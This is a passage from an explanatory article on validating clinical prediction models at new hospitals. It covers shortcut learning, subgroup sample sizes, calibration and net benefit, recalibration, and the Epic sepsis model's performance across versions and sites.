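At the same threshold, sensitivity was 64% at Wills and 87% at Mayo, and PPV was 24% at Wills and 39% at Mayo. The paper reports a specificity of 98% for both, but specificity calculated from its other figures is about 92% at Wills and 89% at Mayo. So sensitivity was higher and specificity lower where melanoma was more common, as in the large study of diagnostic tests.

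Chance could also explain the rise. The Wills test set contained only about 18 nevi that became melanomas, so the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC is wide, roughly 0.76 to 0.97 by a standard formula. The Mayo interval, roughly 0.87 to 0.99, overlaps it. The paper's own interval for Wills, 0.864 to 0.865, is impossibly narrow for so few cases. One of the three other algorithms the team tried on the same patients did slightly worse at Mayo than at Wills. The blood clot study is firmer evidence that case mix can raise a score. A community eye clinic would still be unwise to expect the Mayo results, because its patients would be more like those at Wills, or at even lower risk.

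### When the model recognises the hospital

Combining data from several hospitals can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose that 40% of 1,000 X-rays from hospital A show pneumonia and 5% of 1,000 from hospital B do. A model that only identified the hospital, and scored every X-ray from A higher than every X-ray from B, would have an AUROC of 0.75 without using any information about the lungs. Within either hospital, its AUROC would be 0.5. The hospital's identity is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but isn't a sign of the disease.

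Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) recount in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* how two chest X-ray studies made the problem well known. In 2018, Zech and colleagues showed that a pneumonia detector could identify the hospital system and did worse at outside hospitals. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues found that models for detecting COVID-19 had learned shortcuts instead of signs of the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds scanner makers, surgical ink on skin, chest drains and the left-or-right markers on X-rays to the known shortcuts.

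Recent models still encode which scanner produced an image. Pritha and colleagues studied 460 liver MRI examinations from three scanners. The share of patients with cirrhosis ranged from 38% to 61% across the scanners. A simple classifier could identify the scanner from every model's internal features, with AUROCs from 0.857 to 0.998. A standard statistical adjustment for scanner differences didn't remove this information.

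They also found an error in their own work. One model, trained on data from all three scanners, had an AUROC of 0.726 for cirrhosis on one of them. When they trained it without that scanner's data, the AUROC fell to 0.171, far worse than guessing. The cause was a software fault that had left the image of the liver empty in 115 examinations. Ordinary cross-validation had hidden the fault because every scanner appeared in both the training and test data. Leaving out one scanner at a time is therefore a good check for mistakes as well as for shortcuts.

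A model can carry information about the scanner without using it to make predictions. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the outputs of brain MRI networks can reveal where a scan came from even before the networks are trained. In the liver study, the strength of the scanner signal didn't predict how well a model would work on a new scanner. Changing one feature of an image and observing the output gives better evidence of whether a model uses that feature. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that makes such changes to chest X-rays. The paper found that many publicly available models respond to abnormalities other than the one they are supposed to detect, and that training with the altered images removed this shortcut.

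Doctors insert chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that detects collapsed lungs by looking for drains finds patients who have already been diagnosed. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an older model with an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. The classifiers they built on MedCLIP, a more recent model, scored 0.840 and 0.812. The smaller gap may not be progress, because the labels for drains were poor. Of five X-rays they checked from patients without a collapsed lung, three showed a drain that the labels had missed.

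In their results from a Spanish hospital, the overall AUROC for collapsed lung was 0.875, but it was only 0.801 on X-rays from Philips machines and 0.852 on those from the other manufacturer. The overall figure can exceed both because it also compares X-rays from different machines, and 78 of the 82 collapsed lungs were on Philips X-rays. The published numbers imply that the model ranked a collapsed lung on a Philips X-ray above a normal X-ray from the other manufacturer at least 94% of the time, but only 80% of the time when the normal X-ray was also from a Philips machine.

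The model may have relied on signs of which machine took the X-ray, or the Philips machines may have served sicker patients, whose X-rays look different for medical reasons. Either way, a hospital with only Philips machines should expect a result nearer 0.80. The cause matters more to a developer trying to fix the problem. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that scanner and hospital can be linked to severity and referral, so removing every trace of them could also remove medical information.

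### Results for subgroups

An average over all patients can hide a group for whom the model works badly, so it makes sense to calculate results separately by sex, age, ethnicity, machine and severity. But each group may contain very few people with the disease. The AUROC of 0.852 for the second manufacturer's machines came from 10,970 X-rays, only four of which showed a collapsed lung. If a model found all four, its sensitivity would be 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 100%.

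Having too few people without the disease causes the same problem. In the liver study, only five of the 73 patients from one scanner had no substantial scarring. Moving one of those five from the bottom of the model's ranking to the top would change the AUROC by 0.20. For their main result, Pritha and colleagues instead counted how often the model correctly ordered two patients from the same scanner across all four stages of disease.

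Some groups are nearly absent from test populations. The eye melanoma study included 18 African American patients at Wills and none at Mayo. At the overall Wills rate, fewer than one of those 18 nevi would have turned into melanoma, so the study can't show how well the model detects the change in Black patients. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* (Oladele, Alimi and Olugbara, 2026) names the limited demographic and geographic diversity of eye datasets as one reason benchmark results fall short of clinical readiness.

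Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 people with the disease. If 2% of a subgroup has it, that means testing about 7,000 people from that subgroup. Few hospitals could test that many people from a minority group, so most would have to pool results with others. A paper should at least report the number of people with and without the disease beside every subgroup result.

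A real difference between subgroups can also come from case mix. A model may have a lower AUROC in people over 80 because those without the disease more often have a condition that resembles it. Comparing older and younger patients with the same alternative diagnoses would help show whether age itself is the problem. If a team makes 20 independent subgroup comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one false difference even when the model performs equally well in every subgroup. The team should therefore choose the important subgroups before looking at the results.

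## Running and reading an external validation

Comparing two groups of patients can suggest where a model will struggle, but testing this requires running the model on new patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* divides the work into five steps: obtaining a suitable dataset, making the predictions, measuring their accuracy, assessing whether they would improve decisions, and reporting the results. Researchers make many of the choices that make the result believable before they know how well the model performed.

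### Setting up the test

1. Freeze the model and the threshold. The team records the software version, the image processing and the cut-off for flagging a patient, then applies the model exactly as its developers specified. If the team re-estimates any of the model's weights on the new patients, it is testing a different model. Some commercial models run only on the developer's server, so the team should also make sure that the developer won't update the model halfway through.

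2. Choose a site and period that match the planned use. UK Biobank, a large British research database, enrolled only people aged 40 to 69, so a test on its data leaves doubt about how a model would do in anyone older or younger.

3. Fix the outcome and the time horizon. "Death within 28 days of surgery" is precise enough, while "poor recovery" isn't. Every predictor must be available when the doctor would use the model, which rules out blood loss during an operation if the prediction comes before it. Whoever judges the outcome shouldn't see the predictions. Some patients drop out before the horizon, and counting them all as free of the outcome would make the model look as if it overestimated risk. Statistical methods for incomplete follow-up avoid this.

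4. Set the sample size, using the calculations described below.

5. Decide what to do about missing data. If the developers have a rule for missing values, the test should use it. Most models come without one, so the team may have to try several plausible methods. Simply dropping incomplete records is risky, because doctors tend to order a blood test when they are worried, and the patients who have a result may be sicker than the rest. It is also unrealistic to fill in a missing result with the help of the patient's outcome, since nobody will know the outcome when the model is in use.

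6. Analyse the results as planned. The team should choose the measures in advance and report all of them with confidence intervals.

### How many patients

In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes. They recommended at least 100 events (patients who have the outcome), and ideally 200 or more. Many researchers have used this as a rule of thumb. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue that the number should depend on the model and the setting.

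Riley and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, meaning they will die or need critical care or help with breathing. About 43% of patients deteriorated. For each measure, Riley and colleagues decided how wide a confidence interval they could accept and calculated how many patients that would require.

| Measure | Patients needed |
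|---|---|
| AUROC | 347 |
| Net benefit at a 30% threshold | 407 |
| Ratio of observed to expected events | 423 |
| Calibration slope | 949 |

The study has to meet the largest figure, so it needs 949 patients, of whom about 408 would deteriorate. If 5% of records are likely to be incomplete, it should recruit 999.

Riley and colleagues also simulated smaller studies of a perfectly calibrated model. In 100 studies with 100 patients each, patients with a predicted risk below 5% had observed risks from about 0% to 30%. A hospital that tested the model on so few people could easily reject it for no good reason. With the 233 patients that the 100-event rule implies, the observed risk for a given predicted risk still varied by 20 to 25 percentage points across most of the range. With 949 patients, it varied by 5 to 15 points. Riley and colleagues think that increasing the number to 2,137 would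 be hard to justify, since it reduced the variation only to 5 to 10 points.

Rare outcomes need far larger studies. The standard error of the log of the ratio of observed to expected events is roughly √((1 − p) / (n × p)), where p is the share of patients who have the outcome and n is the number of patients. Estimating the ratio to within about 11% takes 423 patients when p is 43% and about 15,600 when p is 2%.

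### Four kinds of external test

| What changes | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|
| Time: later patients at the same hospital | Changes in outcome rates, treatment or record-keeping |
| Place: patients at other hospitals | Reliance on one hospital's habits and referral patterns |
| Device: a different scanner, camera or laboratory assay | Reliance on features of the equipment |
| Population: for example, children instead of adults | Findings that mean something different in the new group |

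*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a model whose predictions became less accurate over time. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers checked it on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model's average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, deaths had fallen to 2.8% while the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so anyone who monitored only the AUROC would have missed the growing overestimation of risk.

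Testing a model on later patients at the same hospital can't reveal the effect of recording habits that stay the same there. In a study of ovarian tumours described by Van Calster and colleagues, 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals recorded whether each patient was using hormonal therapy. The share of "yes" answers ranged from about 0% to 20% across clinicians. A survey found that some had asked more thoroughly than others and that they disagreed about what counted. A model that uses this answer could predict well for years in one clinic and poorly in another, even if the patients were identical.

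Devices can also inflate results. A model that looks for broken hips on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random test set from its own hospitals. When the researchers matched patients with and without a fracture on age, weight, pain and other characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched them on the scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The best way to isolate the effect of a device is to examine the same patients on different devices.

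A new population can lower a model's AUROC even when nothing is wrong with the model. In a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUROC was 0.76 in the developers' data and 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the outside median to 0.68. About a third of the fall therefore came from the outside patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank by risk. These patients came from clinical trials, which often have narrow entry rules.

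Most tests at a new hospital change the place, period, equipment and patients all at once, so a poor result doesn't show which change caused it. Also testing the model on recent patients at the original hospital helps narrow down the cause. If the model does badly there too, the passage of time is a more likely explanation than the move.

### Tests that are less external than they look

The share of models that appear to be externally validated depends on what a reviewer counts as external validation. In *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review of models for an infection that affects people on dialysis, the share is 14% under a strict definition and 43% under a looser one. *Diagnostic performance of ultrasound characteristics-based artificial intelligence models for thyroid nodules* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classes 16 of its 28 studies as externally validated,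 but its tables list five of those 16 as single-centre. Some of the five may have tested the model only on later patients at the same hospital.

Another common fault is leakage, in which information about the test patients reaches the model during training. It happens easily when each patient contributes many images. A brain MRI scan, for example, consists of many slices, and shuffling all the slices before dividing them puts slices from the same patient in both the training and test sets. The model can then do well by recognising the person. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) cites a critique of MRI studies which found that this inflated accuracy by about 26 percentage points, compared with about 67% accuracy when each patient's slices were kept together. Leakage can also occur between hospitals, because patients move and public image collections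 can overlap.

Public data can make a good external test if the model's developers have never used them. But researchers keep using the same few datasets. Of the 264 Parkinson's studies that Pinto Neto and Pinho reviewed, 46 named one research database, PPMI. Once dozens of teams have published results on a dataset, new developers know which methods score well on it, so it no longer gives an independent test of their choices. Public datasets may also be poorly documented. Some Parkinson's datasets on the public sites UCI and Kaggle don't record how the patients were diagnosed.

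Resetting the threshold on the test data is a harder mistake to spot. Suppose a model flags patients above 0.50 and detects only 60% of the sick ones at a new hospital. The researchers notice that a threshold of 0.35 would have detected 85% with few extra false alarms, and they report that figure. They chose the threshold knowing which patients were sick, so 85% is probably too high an estimate for the next group of patients. A hospital may choose its own threshold, but it should do so on one set of patients and measure the result on another. Repeating a random split of the data until the result looks good is a similar mistake.

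### Reading the calibration figures

Two examples from *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* show why calibration needs more than one number. The first model predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. It was developed on 2,188 patients from one part of a large trial and tested on the other 38,642. The second predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. It was developed on data from Rotterdam and tested on 686 patients from a German study.

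| | Heart attack model | Breast cancer model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Observed / expected events | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| Calibration slope | 0.72 | 1.10 |

Calibration-in-the-large asks whether the predictions are right on average. The easiest version to read is the ratio of observed to expected events. If a model predicts an average risk of 10% and 13% of patients have the outcome, the ratio is 1.3. Statisticians also report calibration-in-the-large as a difference in log-odds, where the ideal value is 0. (The log-odds of a risk p is ln(p / (1 − p)).)

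The calibration slope asks whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount. The analyst fits this equation to the new patients:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

Here b is the slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of a model that has learned accidental patterns in a small training set. If b is 0.72 and a is 0, patients with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of about 17%, and those with a predicted risk of 90% have one of about 83%.

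The heart attack model's predictions were almost exactly right on average, but its high risk estimates were too high. The spread of the breast cancer model's predictions was about right, but there were 27% more recurrences than it predicted. Each model would have passed if the researchers had reported only its better figure.

A graph of observed against predicted risk shows where the errors are if it has a smooth curve through all the patients. Many papers instead sort patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk and plot one dot per group. For the heart attack model, nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20%. The tenth averaged about 40%, so its single dot hid the largest errors, which were among the few patients with even higher predicted risks.

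### Net benefit

The heart attack model's worst errors may hardly matter. A doctor will probably treat a patient as high-risk whether the true figure is 50% or 70%, and the model was well calibrated between 5% and 10%, where a change in the estimate could change the treatment. Net benefit takes this into account by scoring the decisions that follow from the predictions:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

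TP is the number of true positives, FP is the number of false positives, n is the number of patients, and t is the threshold risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. The factor t/(1 − t) converts false positives into the same units as true positives. If t is 10%, this factor is 1/9, so nine unnecessary treatments cancel out the benefit of one necessary treatment.

Suppose 1,000 patients take the test, 100 of them have the disease, and the threshold is 10%. The model's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80 at the hospital that developed it and both 0.70 at a new hospital.

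| | Developer's hospital | New hospital | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 70 | 100 |
| False positives | 180 | 270 | 900 |
| False positives × 1/9 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Net benefit | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.06 is equivalent to finding 60 sick people per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. At the new hospital, sensitivity and specificity are each ten percentage points lower, which reduces the net benefit by a third, to 0.04. The model is still worth using there, because treating everyone and treating no one both have a net benefit of zero at this threshold.

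To be useful, a model needs a net benefit that is both positive and higher than that of treating everyone. If the treatment were so safe that a 2% risk justified it, each false positive would count for only 1/49 of a true positive. Treating everyone would then have a net benefit of 0.082, compared with 0.076 for a test that still had a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.80. The breast cancer model has a positive net benefit at thresholds up to 79%, but below 38% it does no better than treating every patient.

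The same calculation makes ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model with an AUROC of 0.91, look less impressive. At a threshold of 10%, its results for 894 women give a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for operating on all of them. The difference looks small because nearly half of the women had cancer. It is equivalent to sparing about 130 women per 1,000 a needless operation without missing any more cancers, which many patients would consider worthwhile.

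A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds. The team should agree on the range with clinicians and patients before the analysis, because otherwise the team could pick the range where the model looks best. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) describe a British test of the Framingham score, which predicts heart disease and was officially recommended in the UK at the time. The score overestimated risk in men of all ages and had no net benefit at the treatment thresholds then in use.

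### How much performance falls

For the RAISE project, Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022, *Radiology artificial intelligence*) reviewed 535 papers on deep learning in radiology from 2015 to 2019. Of these, 169 (31%) included an external validation, 60 using public data and 109 using data from outside institutions. Of the 109, 77 reported directly comparable figures. Performance in those 77 fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The loss exceeded 10% in 17 of them, or about one in five.

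These papers are old, and the average combines several measures, including accuracy and AUROC. But the comparison is stronger than those in many reviews because it follows the same model from one dataset to another. Other reviews compare studies that tested models internally with different studies that tested them externally. In *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, average sensitivity was 89% in the first group and 83% in the second, while specificity was 83% and 85%. In the thyroid review, diagnostic accuracy was higher in the externally validated studies. This probably doesn't mean that thyroid models improve at a new hospital, because the studies with external tests may have had better models, more data or easier patients.

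In Pinto Neto and Pinho's review of 264 Parkinson's studies, the median accuracy was 95.3%, but only 20 studies tested a model on an independent dataset. Only ten of those allowed a direct comparison between internal and external results. Performance fell in eight and rose in two. A voice model's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from another collection, and a model based on body fluids fell from 0.83 to 0.72. The accuracy of a model that combined several types of data fell only slightly, from 97.5% to 96.2%, while that of a model using electrical recordings of the brain rose from 99.7% to 99.9%.

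No single type of data produced models that reliably held up on outside datasets, and the largest fall in accuracy, 29 percentage points, was in a brain-imaging model. Some of the successful validations used small outside datasets, including one with 42 scans and another with 73.

Models with modest scores sometimes lose little accuracy in external validation. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models that predict whether a patient's symptoms will remit on antipsychotic drugs. The researchers trained models separately on patients with established schizophrenia and patients with a first episode of psychosis, then tested each model on the other group. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 62% to 69% within the groups and 64% to 66% across them. Guessing would score 50%, so the models are unimpressive, but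 their within-group scores were good estimates of how they would perform on the other group.

Published losses in performance are probably smaller than the real ones. Developers have little reason to publicise a test their model failed, and independent researchers get little credit for running one. Collins and colleagues regard publication bias as almost certain and say that journals prefer papers about new models. Kelly and colleagues also suspect it, because so many of the published models did well on both internal and external data. The average loss of 6% is therefore probably a minimum for radiology models of that period.

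### Why the prediction interval matters more than the average

*Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 studies of models that diagnose lupus, an autoimmune disease, or its effects on the kidneys or brain. Average sensitivity was 0.92 in the 20 studies with only internal tests and 0.90 in the nine with external tests. These two averages alone are not enough to conclude that generalisation is nearly a solved problem.

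The 95% confidence interval for the average external sensitivity runs from 0.77 to 0.96 and shows how precisely the nine studies estimate that average. The 95% prediction interval, which shows where the result of a new study of the same kind is likely to fall, runs from 0.32 to 0.99. That range corresponds to missing between 1 and 68 of every 100 people with the disease.

The usual formula explains why the two intervals differ so much:

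prediction interval = average ± t* × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, τ is the standard deviation of the true results across studies, and t* is a multiplier, usually a little above 2. For sensitivity, the calculation uses log-odds. More studies make SE smaller, but they don't reduce τ, because real differences between hospitals, patients and models remain. The published intervals imply that even if hundreds more lupus studies found the same average and spread, the prediction interval would still start below 0.5.

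I², the usual statistic for inconsistency between studies, doesn't show this. It was 38% for the external sensitivity, which the review classes as low. Wang and colleagues warn that I² can't show how much results vary in practice, and they use the prediction interval instead. They also rate the certainty of the external evidence as high, but that rating makes sense only for the average.

The lupus interval covers nine different models and three diagnostic tasks, so it isn't a forecast of how one model would perform in a new hospital. Van Calster and colleagues report a closer example, in which researchers tested a single model that predicts death in hospital from covid-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries.

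| | Average | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Observed / expected deaths | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

At the next hospital, this model could plausibly predict four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many. The average of 0.65 doesn't help a manager plan intensive-care beds much, because their hospital could fall anywhere in that range. The slope is more informative because its whole interval is well below 1, so the predictions will almost certainly be too extreme wherever the hospital is.

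### One validation for everyone, or one for each hospital

Some journals refuse to publish a new model without an external validation, although one outside test can't settle whether the model works. Collins and colleagues call this policy outdated. It encourages researchers to find any small dataset available, or to set aside part of their own data and call it external. They would prefer developers to use all their data to build the model and then examine how its performance varies between sites.

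They recommend internal-external cross-validation. The covid-19 deterioration model was based on data from 74,944 patients in nine regions of the UK. Its developers built a model on eight regions, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this until every region had served as the test. The AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.77 every time. They then built the final model on all nine regions.

Results like these are the best argument for general validation. A hospital in the same health system can reasonably expect a similar AUROC, and its own test might add little except noise. Many hospitals also can't find 949 suitable patients, let alone 408 who deteriorate. If each had to run a full study before using any model, small hospitals would go without models or run studies too small to trust.

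Van Calster and colleagues argue that a model can never be permanently validated. Patients differ between hospitals, staff measure things differently, and both change over time. Even dozens of good results in varied settings would not guarantee that a model will work in the next hospital or the next year. They recommend a local validation before a hospital starts using a model, then regular monitoring and updating. Repeating the local test at intervals is called recurring local validation. Similarly, Riley and colleagues want new tests of the covid-19 deterioration model because vaccines have changed who becomes seriously ill.

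The disagreement is largely about how much performance varies between sites, which researchers can measure. A local study adds less when the prediction interval is narrow and based on hospitals like the one in question, but outside results can't replace a local test when the interval is as wide as in the covid-19 death model. Few models have been tested in enough hospitals to show which situation applies, which favours testing locally by default.

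Calibration usually varies more than the AUROC between places and over time, so a hospital could rely on large outside studies for the AUROC and focus its local test on calibration. Even a small sample can reveal a serious calibration error. With 100 patients, 43 of whom deteriorate, a well-calibrated model would usually have a ratio of observed to expected events between about 0.80 and 1.25. A model that predicted twice as many events as occurred would fall well outside this range, but an error of 10% would not. Hospitals with similar patients and equipment could pool their data to detect smaller errors.

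An image classifier that outputs only "normal" or "abnormal" produces no predicted risks to check, so the local priority is to confirm its sensitivity and specificity on the hospital's own machines.

### Recalibrating a model

If a model ranks patients well but its predicted risks are wrong, the hospital can often repair it without building a new one. The simplest repair adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. In the last year of the EuroSCORE study, the average predicted risk of death was 7.6%, but 2.8% of patients died. Multiplying each patient's odds by about 0.35 would roughly close the gap. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25. The repair would lower those odds to about 0.09, a risk of about 8%.

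If the slope is also wrong, the hospital can estimate both a and b from the calibration equation and use them to convert old risks into new ones. This takes more data, because the slope is harder to estimate than the average. For models that drift over time, Collins and colleagues also mention estimating each predictor's effect from all available years but the baseline risk from the most recent ones.

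As long as b is positive, these repairs don't change the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays the same. Recalibration could fix EuroSCORE, but it couldn't restore the voice model's ability to tell people with Parkinson's disease from people without it, which would require retraining or a different model. The hospital should also test the recalibrated version on patients whose data it didn't use for the repair, for the same reason that it shouldn't choose a threshold and measure the result on the same patients.

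When a model's predicted risks are wrong, recalibrating it is also better than moving the treatment threshold. The threshold depends on the harm of a needless treatment, which doesn't change when the model overestimates risk at a particular hospital.

A model that helps staff prevent deaths can look badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of dying, and staff respond with closer monitoring that saves 10 of the 30 who would have died. Only 20 die, so the model appears to overestimate the risk by half. If the hospital recalibrated it, the model would predict a 20% risk for similar patients, which is correct only if they keep getting the extra monitoring. If 20% were below the threshold for that monitoring, patients could lose it and more of them could die. To avoid this, the hospital needs to record what staff did in response to each prediction, and to keep a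 set of results from before staff could see the model's output.

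## One sepsis model tested across hospitals and definitions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. It contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals, and patients tend to do better if they get antibiotics and fluids early. Doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has it, so a model that monitors the medical record and alerts them sooner could be useful.

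Epic Systems, whose health-record software many US hospitals use, supplies a model that predicts sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Independent researchers have reported overall AUROCs for it from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.94, which would be excellent. Epic released an improved version in the meantime, but much of the range comes from differences in the patients, scores and sepsis definitions that each team used.

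### The first version and its alerts

Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression that adds up weighted items from the patient's record, including laboratory results, radiology and medication, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates each patient's score every 15 or 20 minutes. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes the alert at two Houston hospitals. Once a score reached 6, a pop-up interrupted any doctor or nurse who opened the patient's chart.

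Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis. Staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases (33% sensitivity).

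Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that Michigan had set a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team. A low threshold could explain the number of alerts but not an AUROC of 0.63, which doesn't depend on any threshold.

Singh blamed two choices Epic had made. Epic's developers counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, although billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. They also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. Singh said the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently, and didn't accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. In a study that Dutta and colleagues cite, researchers identified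 sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, at the top of Epic's own range. That result fits Singh's explanation, but the researchers studied different patients, so the labels may not be the only reason.

### When the model follows the doctor

Version 1 also used antibiotics as a predictor. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the resulting alert gives the doctor no new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) call this label leakage in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The model looks accurate in a study because its score reflects the clinicians' own judgement.

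They measured the effect on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan. For each stay, they took the highest score before a cut-off point, and repeated the analysis with three different cut-offs.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before staff had also ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

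In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. (Lactate rises in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.) Researchers who count only predictions made before the patient meets the criteria can therefore still credit the model for predictions based on what staff were already doing.

The figure of 0.47 may slightly understate the model's performance. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours into their stay, and many had tests or treatment before that, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. The highest of several hundred scores tends to be higher than the highest of twenty, even if the patients are equally ill. But a correction for this would have to be very large to turn 0.47 into a useful result.

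The Houston study shows how much PPV and sensitivity depend on timing. The model raised an alert in 7,183 visits. When an alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within 6 hours, the PPV was 7.6% and the sensitivity 14.7%. When it counted if the patient had sepsis at any point in the stay, the PPV was 31.4% and the sensitivity 41.5%. About half of the alerts that were correct by the looser rule came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was 0 minutes. A vendor could truthfully report a PPV of 31.4% for alerts that doctors might find useless.

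### Why version 1 did worse in some hospitals

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. Version 1 of the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. They concluded that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients, even though hospitals with sicker patients have more sepsis to find.

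A sudden change in a hospital's mix of patients can also overwhelm the staff who receive the alerts. EHRIntelligence reported on 24 hospitals in the weeks before and after their first covid-19 case. The share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%. At those rates, a hospital that had 9 of its 100 patients trigger an alert each day before its first case would have had about 14 of 65 do so afterwards. Michigan switched off its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained.

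*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled results for several of Epic's models. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the review covered 22 studies, 34 sites and 2.3 million patients, and the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, below the confidence interval Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. The objection is reasonable, because the reviewers' search ended in August 2025, before the two largest studies of version 2 came out. The 0.65 is good evidence about version 1, which more than 100 organisations were still using that August, but little evidence about version 2.

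### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past records. Epic also switched the training definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, which most researchers use. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and the patient's organ function worsens by at least 2 points on the standard SOFA scale. Researchers usually infer that doctors suspected an infection if the patient's record shows both antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid.

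Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, including emergency visits that ended without admission. Epic had told them that its own AUROCs were between 0.83 and 0.86. (Dutta and colleagues give Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88.)

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
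|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gave 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sepsis cases excluded by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. Version 1 ran unseen on the same patients, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. But version 1's best result here is far above its 0.63 from 2021, so the patients and the way researchers counted them must account for part of the apparent progress from 0.63 to 0.92.

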